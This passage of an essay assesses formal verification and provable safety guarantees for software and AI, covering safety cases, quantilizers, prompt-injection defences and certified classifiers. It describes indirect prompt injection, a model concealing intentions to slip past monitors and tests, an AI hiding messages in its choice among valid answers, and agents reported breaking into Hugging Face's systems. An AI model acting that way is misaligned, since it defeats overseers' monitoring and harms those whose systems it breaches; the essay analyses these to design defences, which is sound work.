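In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to students, found simpler versions and used the theorem in their own work, where a mistake would probably cause trouble. Hardly anyone would do this for proofs about programs, because they are long and dull, and each usually concerns one program.

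Proof assistants answer much of this objection, because the kernel of a proof assistant checks every step of a proof, however dull. Many people also use and examine the same kernel, which gives it the kind of social scrutiny that De Millo and his co-authors valued. But people still have to understand what the theorem states. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, worked for about a week to understand the main theorem about the seL4 operating system kernel well enough to give two lectures on it. Most buyers of a verified product will not do that much work, and few would learn much from it if they did.

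The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He distinguished a program as a mathematical object, which people can prove things about, from a program as something that controls a physical machine. Claims about the machine are empirical, so experiments can support them but no deduction from axioms can establish them. He concluded that verification could not guarantee how a running program would behave.

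Ten verification researchers wrote an angry letter to the journal, objecting that Fetzer was attacking a claim their field did not make. Paulson, in his later reply, also accepts that theorems about the real world are actually about models of it. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the logic than the tone of the dispute suggested.

A security flaw called Spectre, disclosed in January 2018, illustrates Fetzer's distinction. Suppose a program checks that i is less than the length of a list before it reads entry i. Using a simple model of the processor, someone could prove that the program never affects the part of the fast memory associated with entries beyond the end of the list. But many modern processors save time by guessing the result of the check and reading the entry before the check finishes, which leaves traces that an attacker can detect. Experiments showed that the simple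 model did not describe those processors, but no experiment could refute the theorem about the model, which is still true.

Fetzer was right that nobody can be certain about a physical machine. In the notation of Ord and colleagues, P(A) is always less than 1, but we can't tell from Fetzer's argument whether it is, say, 0.6 or 0.999999. Engineers can't deduce that a bridge will stand either, but people cross bridges anyway because there is plenty of evidence for the models used to design them.

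A proof can still save a great deal of work. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of the seL4 kernel, wrote that the proof took 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", because anyone attacking or reviewing the kernel's proven properties now had to look at the assumptions instead of the code.

### Perfection and independent evidence

Engineers who want more confidence than one argument can provide often add a second safeguard. Suppose a reactor has two automatic shutdown systems, and each fails one time in a thousand when needed. As with two proof checkers, we can multiply the two figures to get one in a million only if the failures are independent. If both systems always fail on the same occasions, the chance that neither works is still one in a thousand.

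Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a case where multiplying is justified. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), they suggest making the backup so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in operation. They then estimate the probability that it is perfect instead of its failure rate. Whether the backup is perfect does not depend on which demand arrives, so it cannot be "less perfect" on the demands that defeat the main system. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the backup is imperfect, then even if an imperfect backup would fail every time the main system does,

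P(both fail on a demand) ≤ 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A formal proof is useful here because it can be strong evidence that a small backup system is perfect. The same reasoning supports the self-driving design in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex driving program.

A program is correct if it meets its specification. To be perfect, it must also have the right specification, and its environment must behave as the proof assumes. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can reliably quantify confidence in a program's perfection for security, where the assumptions must also cover whatever an attacker might do. Little data exists to check such an estimate.

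Multiplying also fails if a single mistake undermines both estimates. Suppose the reactor's engineers underestimated how fast the pressure can rise. They used the wrong figure in the simulations that established the main system's failure rate and again in the backup's proof. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake like this, and it would make both systems act too late, the combined risk is

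1/10,000 + 9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/9,900.

The shared assumption makes the system about a hundred times as dangerous as the multiplication suggested. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term for doubts that affect both systems.

The Airbus at Warsaw had a similar weakness, because one unusual landing prevented both of the signals that could have released its spoilers.

Physicists studying the risk from black holes that CERN's collider might produce tried to make their safety arguments less dependent on one another. They first argued from several theories that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, current physics still implied that the black hole couldn't shed its electric charge. Only a black hole that could shed its charge would be dangerous at the collider yet harmless when produced by cosmic rays. If the argument about charge was wrong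 too, black holes of the dangerous kind would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Someone could therefore reject the theory of black-hole evaporation and still have a good reason to think the collider is safe. All three arguments use models of how black holes form and behave, so they are not entirely independent, but an error in one would not necessarily invalidate the others.

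Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and asking a separate team to argue that the danger is real. If a model predicts small accidents as well as large ones, people can compare its predictions with the small accidents that happen. If a plant's model predicts one minor pressure leak in ten years and the plant has had four in one year, the plant has a problem, even if nobody has been hurt.

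### Are the remaining failures worse?

A proof prevents the failures its authors thought of, so those that remain are more likely to surprise people. It does not follow that they are also worse. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year, and two of those failures are catastrophic and lie outside the model. If a proof eliminates the other 98, the average failure becomes much worse because only the catastrophes remain, but there are still two catastrophes a year.

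Surprise can still increase the damage, because nobody has trained for the event or built a way to stop it. Some unanticipated failures also hardly matter, such as the misplaced dashes in front of a Hebrew letter.

A false assumption is also likely to affect every copy of a system at once. If 10,000 heaters each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a worn relay failing this year, about one will fail. If instead there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all of them share a fatal design mistake, the expected number of failures is still one, but all 10,000 could fail together and start more fires in one night than a fire brigade can handle.

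The flaw in WPA2 was this widespread because it was in the standard that manufacturers followed. Unverified software can have equally widespread flaws, because its copies are identical too. A proof increases this risk only if it leads people to use one design where they would otherwise have used several. This plausibly happens, but nobody has measured how often.

The most worrying possibility is that a proof will lead users to relax other precautions. Suppose an unverified controller has a one in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous mistake each year, and an operator catches 99 per cent of these mistakes, leaving a risk of one in 100,000 per year. If a proof makes mistakes ten times rarer and the owner therefore dismisses the operator, the risk rises to one in 10,000, ten times what it was before the proof. The proof would have to make mistakes at least a hundred times rarer to make up for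 the loss of the operator.

Murray and van Oorschot have some evidence that people misunderstand what proofs offer. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned the seL4 kernel alongside words such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" and "bug free", although the project's own website carefully explained that the proofs did not guarantee this. The count is a crude measure because it includes pages that reject the claim. It also doesn't show whether anyone dropped other safeguards because they believed the kernel was unhackable.

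They also describe a case where a stated exception to a proof mattered. A theorem about seL4 showed that the kernel prevented programs in separate partitions from passing information to each other through stored data. The researchers who proved it warned that they had not ruled out a channel through parts of the processor that the kernel never read. Within a month, Anna Lyons found one on the type of processor for which they had verified the kernel. The processor kept a small record for coordinating access to memory, and the kernel did not clear it when switching between programs, so one program could conceivably use it to signal to another. The researchers then used proof to search a more detailed model of the processor for other data left behind after a switch.

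The warning was accurate, and further proof work helped address the problem. But a user who knew only that the kernel had a proof of isolation would have been wrong about what it isolated.

A proof can also require changes that reduce security or usefulness. The seL4 theorem applied only if the kernel's system for passing on signals from devices was switched off, which many users would find a severe restriction. Two researchers made the WireGuard protocol easier to analyse by adding a message, which slowed the opening exchange. Outsiders could not tell whether this message stopped a real attack or only made the proof easier. Murray and van Oorschot imagine a system in which every change made for a proof is useless against real attacks, but they say that such cases may be rare or nonexistent.

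There is good evidence that people overstate what proofs cover and that what the proofs leave out can matter. Murray and van Oorschot do not document a case in which users dropped a precaution because of a proof and were harmed as a result. It is reasonable to plan for this danger, but its size is unknown.

### Safety cases

Presenting a proof together with everything else that must be true for the system to be safe can discourage this kind of overconfidence. A safety case does this through a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

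A small safety case for the heater might claim that it will not burn anyone. The probabilities here are invented.

| What has to be true | Support | Chance it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The thermostat's rule keeps the modelled temperature at or below 48 degrees | Machine-checked proof | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The temperature never rises by more than 3 degrees a minute | Measurements in several rooms | 1 in 1,000 |
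| The relay cuts the current on command | Test records | 1 in 500 |
| Nobody can touch a part that is much hotter than the sensor | Inspection of the grille | 1 in 100 |

The chance that at least one of these is false is at most the sum of the four probabilities, about 1.3 per cent, even if the errors share a cause. The proof contributes less than a ten-thousandth of that sum. Another year spent checking the proof would be wasted, whereas a finer grille that reduced the last probability to one in 1,000 would lower the sum to 0.4 per cent.

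OpenAI proposed something along these lines for training AI in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in late September 2026 after a series of incidents. In July, AI agents that it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. They have three parts:

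- To train models to behave as intended, developers would check the training data and avoid rewarding models that cheat. They would also track whether a model recognises that someone is testing it.
- To contain models during training, developers would repeatedly attack their own isolated test environments using partly trained versions of the model.
- To monitor models, they would watch for harmful actions as they happen and keep records that nobody can alter later.

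Developers would write the safety case before training began. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review it, and any of them could stop the training. The managers responsible for a training run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to an urgent alert in time, training would pause automatically.

These safeguards are tests, barriers and alarms rather than mathematical proofs. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was reporting that OpenAI had introduced safety cases, along with layers of protection to avoid depending on any one safeguard.

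Those layers may not multiply confidence if they share a weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring works better when a model writes out its intentions in its reasoning. If the tests of a model's behaviour also depend on reading that reasoning, a model that learned to conceal its intentions could get past both the monitoring and the tests. A barrier that cuts the computers off from the internet does not depend on the model's honesty, so it is more likely to be independent of the other layers, though a capable model may search for holes in it.

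The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but thought that even following all of them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of risks, and wanted developers to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Doing so would give them more of the small failures that Ord and colleagues recommend studying.

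The heater's safety case has the weakness that thezvi describes. It covers only burns, not electric shock, so the casing could be live even if all four rows are true. A safety case is an argument, so the formula of Ord and colleagues applies to it too. The Brookhaven report was a careful written argument for safety, and its flaw went unnoticed for five years. A thick document with several signatures could also reassure people the way the word "proved" does.

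A safety case therefore makes more of the problem visible to people who can act on it, though it does not remove the problem. An electrician who does not understand the induction proof can still notice that nobody has considered the casing. Murray and van Oorschot observed that outside certification laboratories, few people have any incentive to check whether a proof's assumptions still hold. A manager whose performance review depends on those assumptions would have an incentive to check them, but she might also have a deadline for releasing the product. Her check is more likely to find mistakes if some of the people who can veto the work do not share that deadline.

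## What a guarantee costs in performance and labour

A formal guarantee may make a system worse at its task. When the engineer lowers the heater's switch-off point to make the proof succeed, the room stays cooler. The system may also handle fewer tasks, because a proof for an electric heater does not extend to a wood stove, which keeps burning after the "off" command. Producing the guarantee takes work too, since someone has to measure the heater, write the specification and find the invariant.

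Extra work can sometimes recover lost performance. If the engineer measures the element and shows that it never adds more than 3 degrees a minute, she can return the switch-off point to 45 degrees. Similarly, the safe-distance rule for cars reduces road capacity a lot or hardly at all, depending on how hard engineers can guarantee the cars will brake.

### Quantilizers

An AI system that always picks the action with the highest score may pick one that nobody wanted. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

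Taylor proposed a compromise called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction.

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions outside the best fraction have P(a) = 0. Those inside have P(a) = γ(a)/q, because they made up a share q of the original distribution and now make up all of it. So P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

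Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1 per cent would cause a disaster at most one time in 10,000. The risk reaches this limit only if all the disastrous actions score in the top 1 per cent.

This bound holds for every possible c, including harms nobody has thought of, so the developer doesn't have to define harm. That avoids much of the specification gap, but the developer has to know that the trusted distribution is safe.

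No other rule with the same guarantee scores higher than the quantilizer. If a rule chose some action a with probability greater than γ(a)/q, it would break the bound in the case where a was the only harmful action. The best any rule can do is choose the highest-scoring actions with the maximum probability the bound allows, as the quantilizer does.

To see how much the protection reduces performance, suppose the scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One plan in a million is disastrous, and one in a million is brilliant, scoring far above 100.

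| Fraction q | Average score of ordinary plans | Highest possible chance of disaster | Chance of the brilliant plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitating a person) | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 95 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.995 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The quantilizer loses very little performance on ordinary work. It mostly gives up the brilliant plan, which a system that took the highest-scoring option would choose every time. The last two columns are the same because the quantilizer does not distinguish a rare good idea from a rare disaster with a high score.

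MIRI notes that quantilization depends strongly on the trusted distribution and works badly in some settings, such as those where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. People's good and bad results may roughly cancel out, but a quantilizer with a faulty score could keep the bad results and lose the good ones.

The guarantee also weakens over a long series of decisions. If a quantilizer with q = 1/2 makes 20 decisions in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the trusted distribution. This doesn't matter if the total harm is the sum of the harms of the separate actions, but sometimes the harm depends on the pattern. Suppose a program buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the record as a program. Each trade is harmless by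 itself, but the sequence could encode a computer virus. The developer can restore the original bound by applying the method once to the whole sequence, but this leaves much less room to improve each decision.

### AI agents that cannot obey planted instructions

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of safety guarantees for AI agents. An agent built on a language model may read emails and web pages, then send messages or make payments. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, for example, and the agent may obey it as if it came from the user.

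Many defences train the model to ignore such instructions or use a second model to detect them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past a combination of two of these defences every time, and past 12 others about as easily.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, relies on the agent's structure instead:

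1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program of the steps needed.
2. As the program runs, it puts emails and other outside data into variables. The planning model never sees what is in them.
3. If a step requires reading the data, a separate model with no power to act reads it and puts its answer in another variable.
4. Each variable has labels that record whether its contents come from an untrusted source and who may read them. The system checks the labels before any action that matters, and blocks the action if it breaks the policy.

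Anything the agent derives from data inherits that data's labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. As long as the labels and the policy are right, an instruction hidden in an email cannot make the agent take a forbidden action.

The policy also blocks some legitimate actions. Kolluri and colleagues report that guarantees of this kind reduced the task completion rate on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent, both in CaMeL and in FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. AgentDojo is a standard set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work.

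They consider the comparison unfair. It counts only the tasks that the guarded agent finishes with no human help, but lets the unguarded agent do anything. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve any action that matters. Kolluri and colleagues therefore compared agents that all had to ask for approval whenever the rules did not show an action to be safe. They also built a new agent, Prudentia, which knows the policy and plans around it. These are their results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

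| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed for all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, so a person approves every action that matters | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Measured this way, the guarantee improves performance because people don't have to approve actions that are provably within the policy. Several of the researchers had also designed FIDES, so they had an interest in finding a measure that favoured it, but the argument is sound for anyone who would otherwise check each action. A user who accepts the risk of letting an unguarded agent act alone can still get more done.

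Prudentia also reduces the number of approvals by asking the user to vouch for data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. The guarantee then depends on the user noticing if an attacker wrote one of the items.

In the WASP test, the guarded agent, Prudentia, completed at least as many tasks as the unguarded agent with all four models on both sites, and it needed no approvals. Each of the test's 84 cases asks an agent to post a comment or upvote a post on a simulated website where someone has planted malicious instructions. These instructions diverted the unguarded agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. With o4-mini on a copy of Reddit, Prudentia completed 64 per cent of tasks, against 36 per cent for the unguarded agent. But these tasks suit a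 system that hides the text from its planner, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

Other tasks do not suit such systems. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. An agent paying a bill, for example, can decide in advance to read the file and send the money. On a real shopping site, the checkout page may tell it to log in first, which is a helpful instruction from an outside source. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that each require a change of plan and include helpful instructions like this one. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness. Filters that remove suspicious instructions did no better, because they also removed the helpful ones, and agents using them completed almost no tasks.

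This is a loss of coverage, and its size depends on the mix of tasks. Li and colleagues chose tasks that would expose it, but few of AgentDojo's tasks reveal it. Neither set of tasks shows how often real users need an agent to act on what it reads.

The guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so it does not cover malicious instructions in a tool's own description. It also does not cover ordinary mistakes. An agent that misunderstands which meeting to cancel and deletes the wrong one has still followed the policy. Agents that keep notes between requests give attackers another way to attack, because an instruction saved on Monday could take effect on Thursday. *SPA* (2026) extends the guarantee to such agents by keeping the labels on saved data, and it too reports a trade-off between security and usefulness.

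### Certified image classifiers

Image classifiers with robustness certificates pay a different price, which comes from the method of proof. For large networks, researchers mostly obtain certificates by randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise of strength σ to each, and takes the network's most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability p, and p is above one half, then no change to the picture smaller than

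R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the certified radius R is 0.5.

Doubling the noise would double the radius if p stayed the same, but noisier pictures are harder to recognise. If p fell to 0.69, Φ⁻¹(p) would be 0.5 and the radius would shrink to 0.25. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) explain in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that no single noise level works well for both small and large radii. A developer who wants protection against larger changes must therefore accept lower accuracy at small ones.

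They reduced this loss by letting a second network choose the noise level for each picture. The certificate is still valid if the chosen level stays the same for all pictures within the certified radius, so they used smoothing to certify the choice as well. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this improved certified accuracy by 15.6 per cent at radius 0.5 and 20 per cent at radius 0.75, compared with earlier methods that also varied the noise. These are relative gains, so a 15.6 per cent improvement would raise an accuracy of 50 per cent to about 58 per cent.

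The method takes about 60 per cent more computation than ordinary smoothing, which in this set-up already runs the network about a hundred times to classify one picture. A certificate takes more runs. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies.

The certified changes are tiny. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, which usually run from 0 to 1. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of the changes to each number. A radius of 0.5 allows every number to change by about 0.009, or less than 1 per cent of the range. Brightening the whole picture by 5 per cent of the range is a change of 2.8, which the certificate does not cover. It would not normally cover a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign either.

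### Verified programs that are faster

Verified software does not have to be slow, because people check the proof before the program runs. A proof can even make a program faster, because programmers can safely use a shortcut once they have proved that it gives the right result.

SampCert is a verified program that generates random noise for differential privacy, a method of protecting individuals in published statistics. The noise has to follow an exact distribution, and bugs in random number generators have destroyed the privacy of real systems. According to slides from Lean, SampCert produces one common kind of noise more than twice as fast as the existing library diffprivlib. Amazon uses SampCert in a commercial service for analysing shared data. The team wrote its own tool to extract the program from Lean without using Lean's compiler, so users have to trust that tool.

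Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, as engineers rewrite it in the programming language Rust. The engineers do not have to limit themselves to features that are easy to verify, and they can keep optimising the code for particular processors while others adapt the proofs.

The slides promote Lean, and the evidence for SampCert's speed is one comparison with one library. That comparison still shows that verification need not slow a program down. However, both programs do jobs that mathematicians had already defined exactly. A developer who wanted to replace a chatbot with a verified program would have no such definition.

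### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

A thermostat shows why. Take any program Q, and build a thermostat that runs Q first with the heating off. If Q ever finishes, the thermostat switches the element on for good. This thermostat is dangerous if Q finishes and safe if Q runs for ever. An algorithm that correctly judged every thermostat would therefore also tell us whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. (His proof assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer someone could in principle check every state, but there are far too many.)

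An engineer needs only one thermostat that she can prove safe, so she can reject the one containing Q without finding out whether Q finishes. Omohundro gives the same answer to critics who object that reality is too complicated. Engineers design systems, so they can choose designs that they are able to analyse. Chip makers, for instance, follow design rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave.

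An engineer who requires a proof of safety gives up every safe design that she cannot prove safe. This hardly matters for thermostats, but much more for neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large for today's verification tools, and Ammann largely agrees. The proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI therefore mostly leave the network unproven and check its outputs, which limits them to outputs that a proof can cover.

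### Two impossibility arguments

Some researchers claim that mathematics rules out much more than Rice's theorem does. Their theorems also have specifications, which people can misread just as they can misread the specification in a safety proof.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* claims that, above some level of complexity, no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits usually have no description much shorter than themselves. If P(x) means that behaviour x complies with a policy, the paper proves that for any sound verifier and any large enough n, the verifier cannot prove a statement of the form

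P(x) and K(x) > n.

Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove any string to be more complex than a certain limit. A verifier therefore cannot prove both that a behaviour x is safe, P(x), and that x is more complex than this limit, even if P(x) is easy to prove. But to certify that the behaviour is safe, it only has to prove P(x).

A simple policy shows that the paper's conclusion does not follow. Suppose a binary string complies if its first digit is 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies the paper's assumption that safe behaviours are plentiful, and many of them are as complex as a string can be. A verifier can still certify every one of them by checking the first digit. Similarly, a log of a car's speeds may be long and random, but a verifier can check that each speed is below the limit.

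The paper sensibly recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, but this conflicts with its own claim. It defines certification as the existence of a proof that its verifier accepts, so a system would have nothing to attach if some safe behaviour had no such proof.

The paper also defines a behaviour as a single input with a single output, whereas a safety proof normally has to cover all the inputs a system might receive. Gödel showed that some true claims about all inputs cannot be proved in a given formal system, but his result does not establish whether these include safety claims about any system that people want to build.

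*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five impossibility arguments, one of which is that checking a system for safety on every input is coNP-complete. No known method solves coNP-complete problems quickly in every case, so there may be systems whose safety would take longer than the age of the universe to check. But this difficulty again comes from having to judge whatever system one is given. A developer can instead build the proof along with the system, and checking a finished proof is usually quick.

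He also argues that safe systems are such a tiny fraction of all possible systems that finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. Programs that sort lists correctly are also a tiny fraction of all possible programs, but people write them every day because they do not choose programs at random.

Yao concludes that developers must limit what AI can do, accept some risk they cannot remove, or invent other approaches to safety. His theorems do not establish that these are the only options. However, advocates of provable designs already accept limits on what AI can do in exchange for a guarantee.

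### Can a provable tool replace an agent?

How much people give up for a guarantee depends on which jobs they can give to a system with proven outputs. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool used by about a million programmers, likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but objects to treating this as a substitute for making general AI safe. He expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems for those tasks, and someone will have to deal with the risks.

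He also thinks that "tool AI", which answers questions but does not act, will not stay a tool. Someone will ask it for the best action, expressed as robot commands, and connect its answer to the robot. A few lines of code that repeat the question turn the tool into an agent.

Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a gatekeeper checks only a network's answers and their proofs, not how the network found them. He believes such a system could solve any problem people want solved as well as an agent with its own goals could.

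This works for problems like scheduling trains, where a railway can state the rules formally and a checker can test the timetable. For other jobs, no one can write the specification. A doctor who wants to know whether a mole looks cancerous cannot define "looks cancerous" in mathematics, which is why she would use a learned system. Hatfield-Dodds seems right that many problems would be left over. In the discussion of Ammann's defence of Guaranteed Safe AI, one commenter asked what share of economically valuable work a formal approach could cover. Ammann had argued that more areas are suitable than people think, and that many narrow systems could together cover a wide range, but she gave no estimate.

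Omohundro accepts that people can easily turn a tool into an agent. He proposes putting checkpoints around whatever the agent might control, so that a robot, for example, would refuse any command that came without a valid proof. This would be easier if powerful AI needed enormous data centres, which governments could regulate, but he worries that small models on phones may become dangerous too. His plan therefore protects only machines whose owners install a checkpoint.

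Proven answers can also carry hidden messages. If 1,024 designs all meet a specification, an AI can send an accomplice ten bits of information by choosing which one to give. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI could only give it or withhold it. But most practical problems have many acceptable answers, so the engineer would have to add rules that pick one, such as the cheapest design, with ties broken alphabetically. The AI would then have to prove that no other design meets all the rules, which is often much harder than proving that one design works. Ammann would accept a limit on the number of possible answers where uniqueness is too hard to prove.

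### The falling cost of proofs

The labour cost has changed more than the other two. Verifying the seL4 kernel, a program of 7,500 lines, took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools. At that rate, few companies could afford to verify much of their software.

By 2026, AI systems were doing much of this kind of work. Ilya Sergey used Anthropic's Claude to help verify rules that stop programs in Move, a language for financial contracts, from misusing references to data. The work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Lean's slides give an estimate of five to six months without AI, which would make the work four or five times as fast. Claude handled routine cases and repaired proofs after changes, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies himself, and one of the hard parts took two days. The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the time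 without AI is a guess and a set of rules on paper is easier to verify than a working kernel.

Other projects needed even less human help. AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip on their own, though its unproven parts had bugs. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far longer than a team of people could write in a reasonable time.

On real-world programs, Lean's standard methods still take disproportionately longer as the code grows. Signal Shot, a project supported by Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation, aims to verify the protocol and Rust code of the messaging service Signal. Lean's developers had to build a new framework for it because the old one would have made the work "too slow and painful".

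These savings are mostly in finding proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agreed on its meaning centuries before anyone proved it. Lean-zip could copy the behaviour of an existing program. In most engineering, people also have to write the specification and build a model of the world.

Suppose a software project needs 80 weeks of proof and 20 weeks of specification and modelling. If AI makes the proofs five times as fast, the total falls from 100 weeks to 36. A power grid project might instead need 20 weeks of proof and 80 weeks of specification and modelling, so the same speedup would only reduce the total to 84 weeks.

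Faster proofs somewhat reduce the work of writing specifications. An engineer who can get a proof result in an hour can try a draft specification, find that it forbids something useful or allows something dangerous, and correct it the same day. When a proof took months, she might have had time for only one attempt.

There is less evidence that AI can take over writing the specification. In the VERINA test of 2025, the best model wrote a satisfactory specification for only about half of the tasks. Li and colleagues found a similar difficulty with Progent, a defence that controls which tools an AI agent may use and updates its policy as the agent works. Progent became much less useful when the agent had more tools, because accurate policies were hard to set.

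Ammann expects AI to help build models of the world by suggesting parts of a model and mining the scientific literature. But she does not want to automate the work completely, because a mistaken or dishonest AI could then introduce errors into the assumptions behind the proof. Human experts would still have to check every part, so some labour would remain even if AI could build the whole model.

Dickson doubted that AI would soon provide adequate models of the physical world, and success with software gives little reason to think otherwise. Programmers have a complete description of their program, and processor makers publish how their chips should behave. But someone still has to test tyres on snow to find out how well a car brakes there. A proof about pandemics or propaganda would require a model of a cell, a human body or a society, and none of the verified programs described here needed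 one.

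## Whether safer but weaker systems get adopted

If a guarantee makes a system worse at its job, people may simply choose another system. Sceptics of provably safe AI build a general argument on this:

1. A guaranteed system performs worse, costs more or does fewer jobs than its rivals.
2. Buyers and developers choose mainly on performance and price.
3. So few people will use the guaranteed system.
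4. A safe system reduces risk only where people use it in place of a riskier one.
5. So the guarantee will hardly reduce the total risk.

The first premise holds for some guarantees but not others. Certified image classifiers are less accurate than uncertified ones, but the verified noise generator SampCert runs faster than the library it competes with. A guaranteed substitute for a chatbot would lose most of the chatbot's uses, because nobody can specify those uses. The second premise depends on who is buying and what the law requires. The fourth has an exception that matters greatly for AI.

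### What low adoption does to the total risk

Suppose each unguaranteed system of some kind has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and a guaranteed version has a 0.01 per cent chance. If the guaranteed version gets 5 per cent of the use, the average risk is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 0.01% ≈ 0.95%.

Now suppose a weaker safeguard, such as better testing and an alarm, reduces the risk only to 0.3 per cent but is so cheap that it gets 80 per cent of the use. The average is then

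0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.44%.

The guaranteed system would need about 57 per cent of total use to do as well. A stronger proof would not help, because with only 5 per cent of total use, even a system with no risk would leave the average risk at 0.95 per cent.

Both options can be available at once, however. If 5 per cent of users choose the guarantee and 80 per cent of the others choose the cheap safeguard, the average falls slightly further, to 0.42 per cent. But if that 5 per cent run the power stations and hospitals where half of the possible damage could occur, the guarantee nearly halves the expected damage.

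The average risk over users is a reasonable guide to accidents that harm only the people near the system, but it misleads when one system can harm everyone. Suppose either of two AI systems could cause a global catastrophe. The one with a safety guarantee has 99 per cent of the users and a risk of 0.01 per cent, while the other has 1 per cent of the users and a risk of 1 per cent. The average over users is 0.02 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 per cent, fifty times as high, because the second system can harm everyone however few people use it.

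More adoption still helps in this situation, but even one developer that doesn't switch limits how much. If ten developers each run a system with an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent. If nine of them switch to the guaranteed design, that chance falls to 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the tenth developer's system.

A guarantee on the target of an attack is an exception to the fourth premise. A water company that installs a provably secure firewall makes its pumps harder for any AI system to attack, including systems whose developers refuse every safeguard. Only the company has to adopt the firewall, and it gets the benefit itself.

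### Why customers turn proofs down

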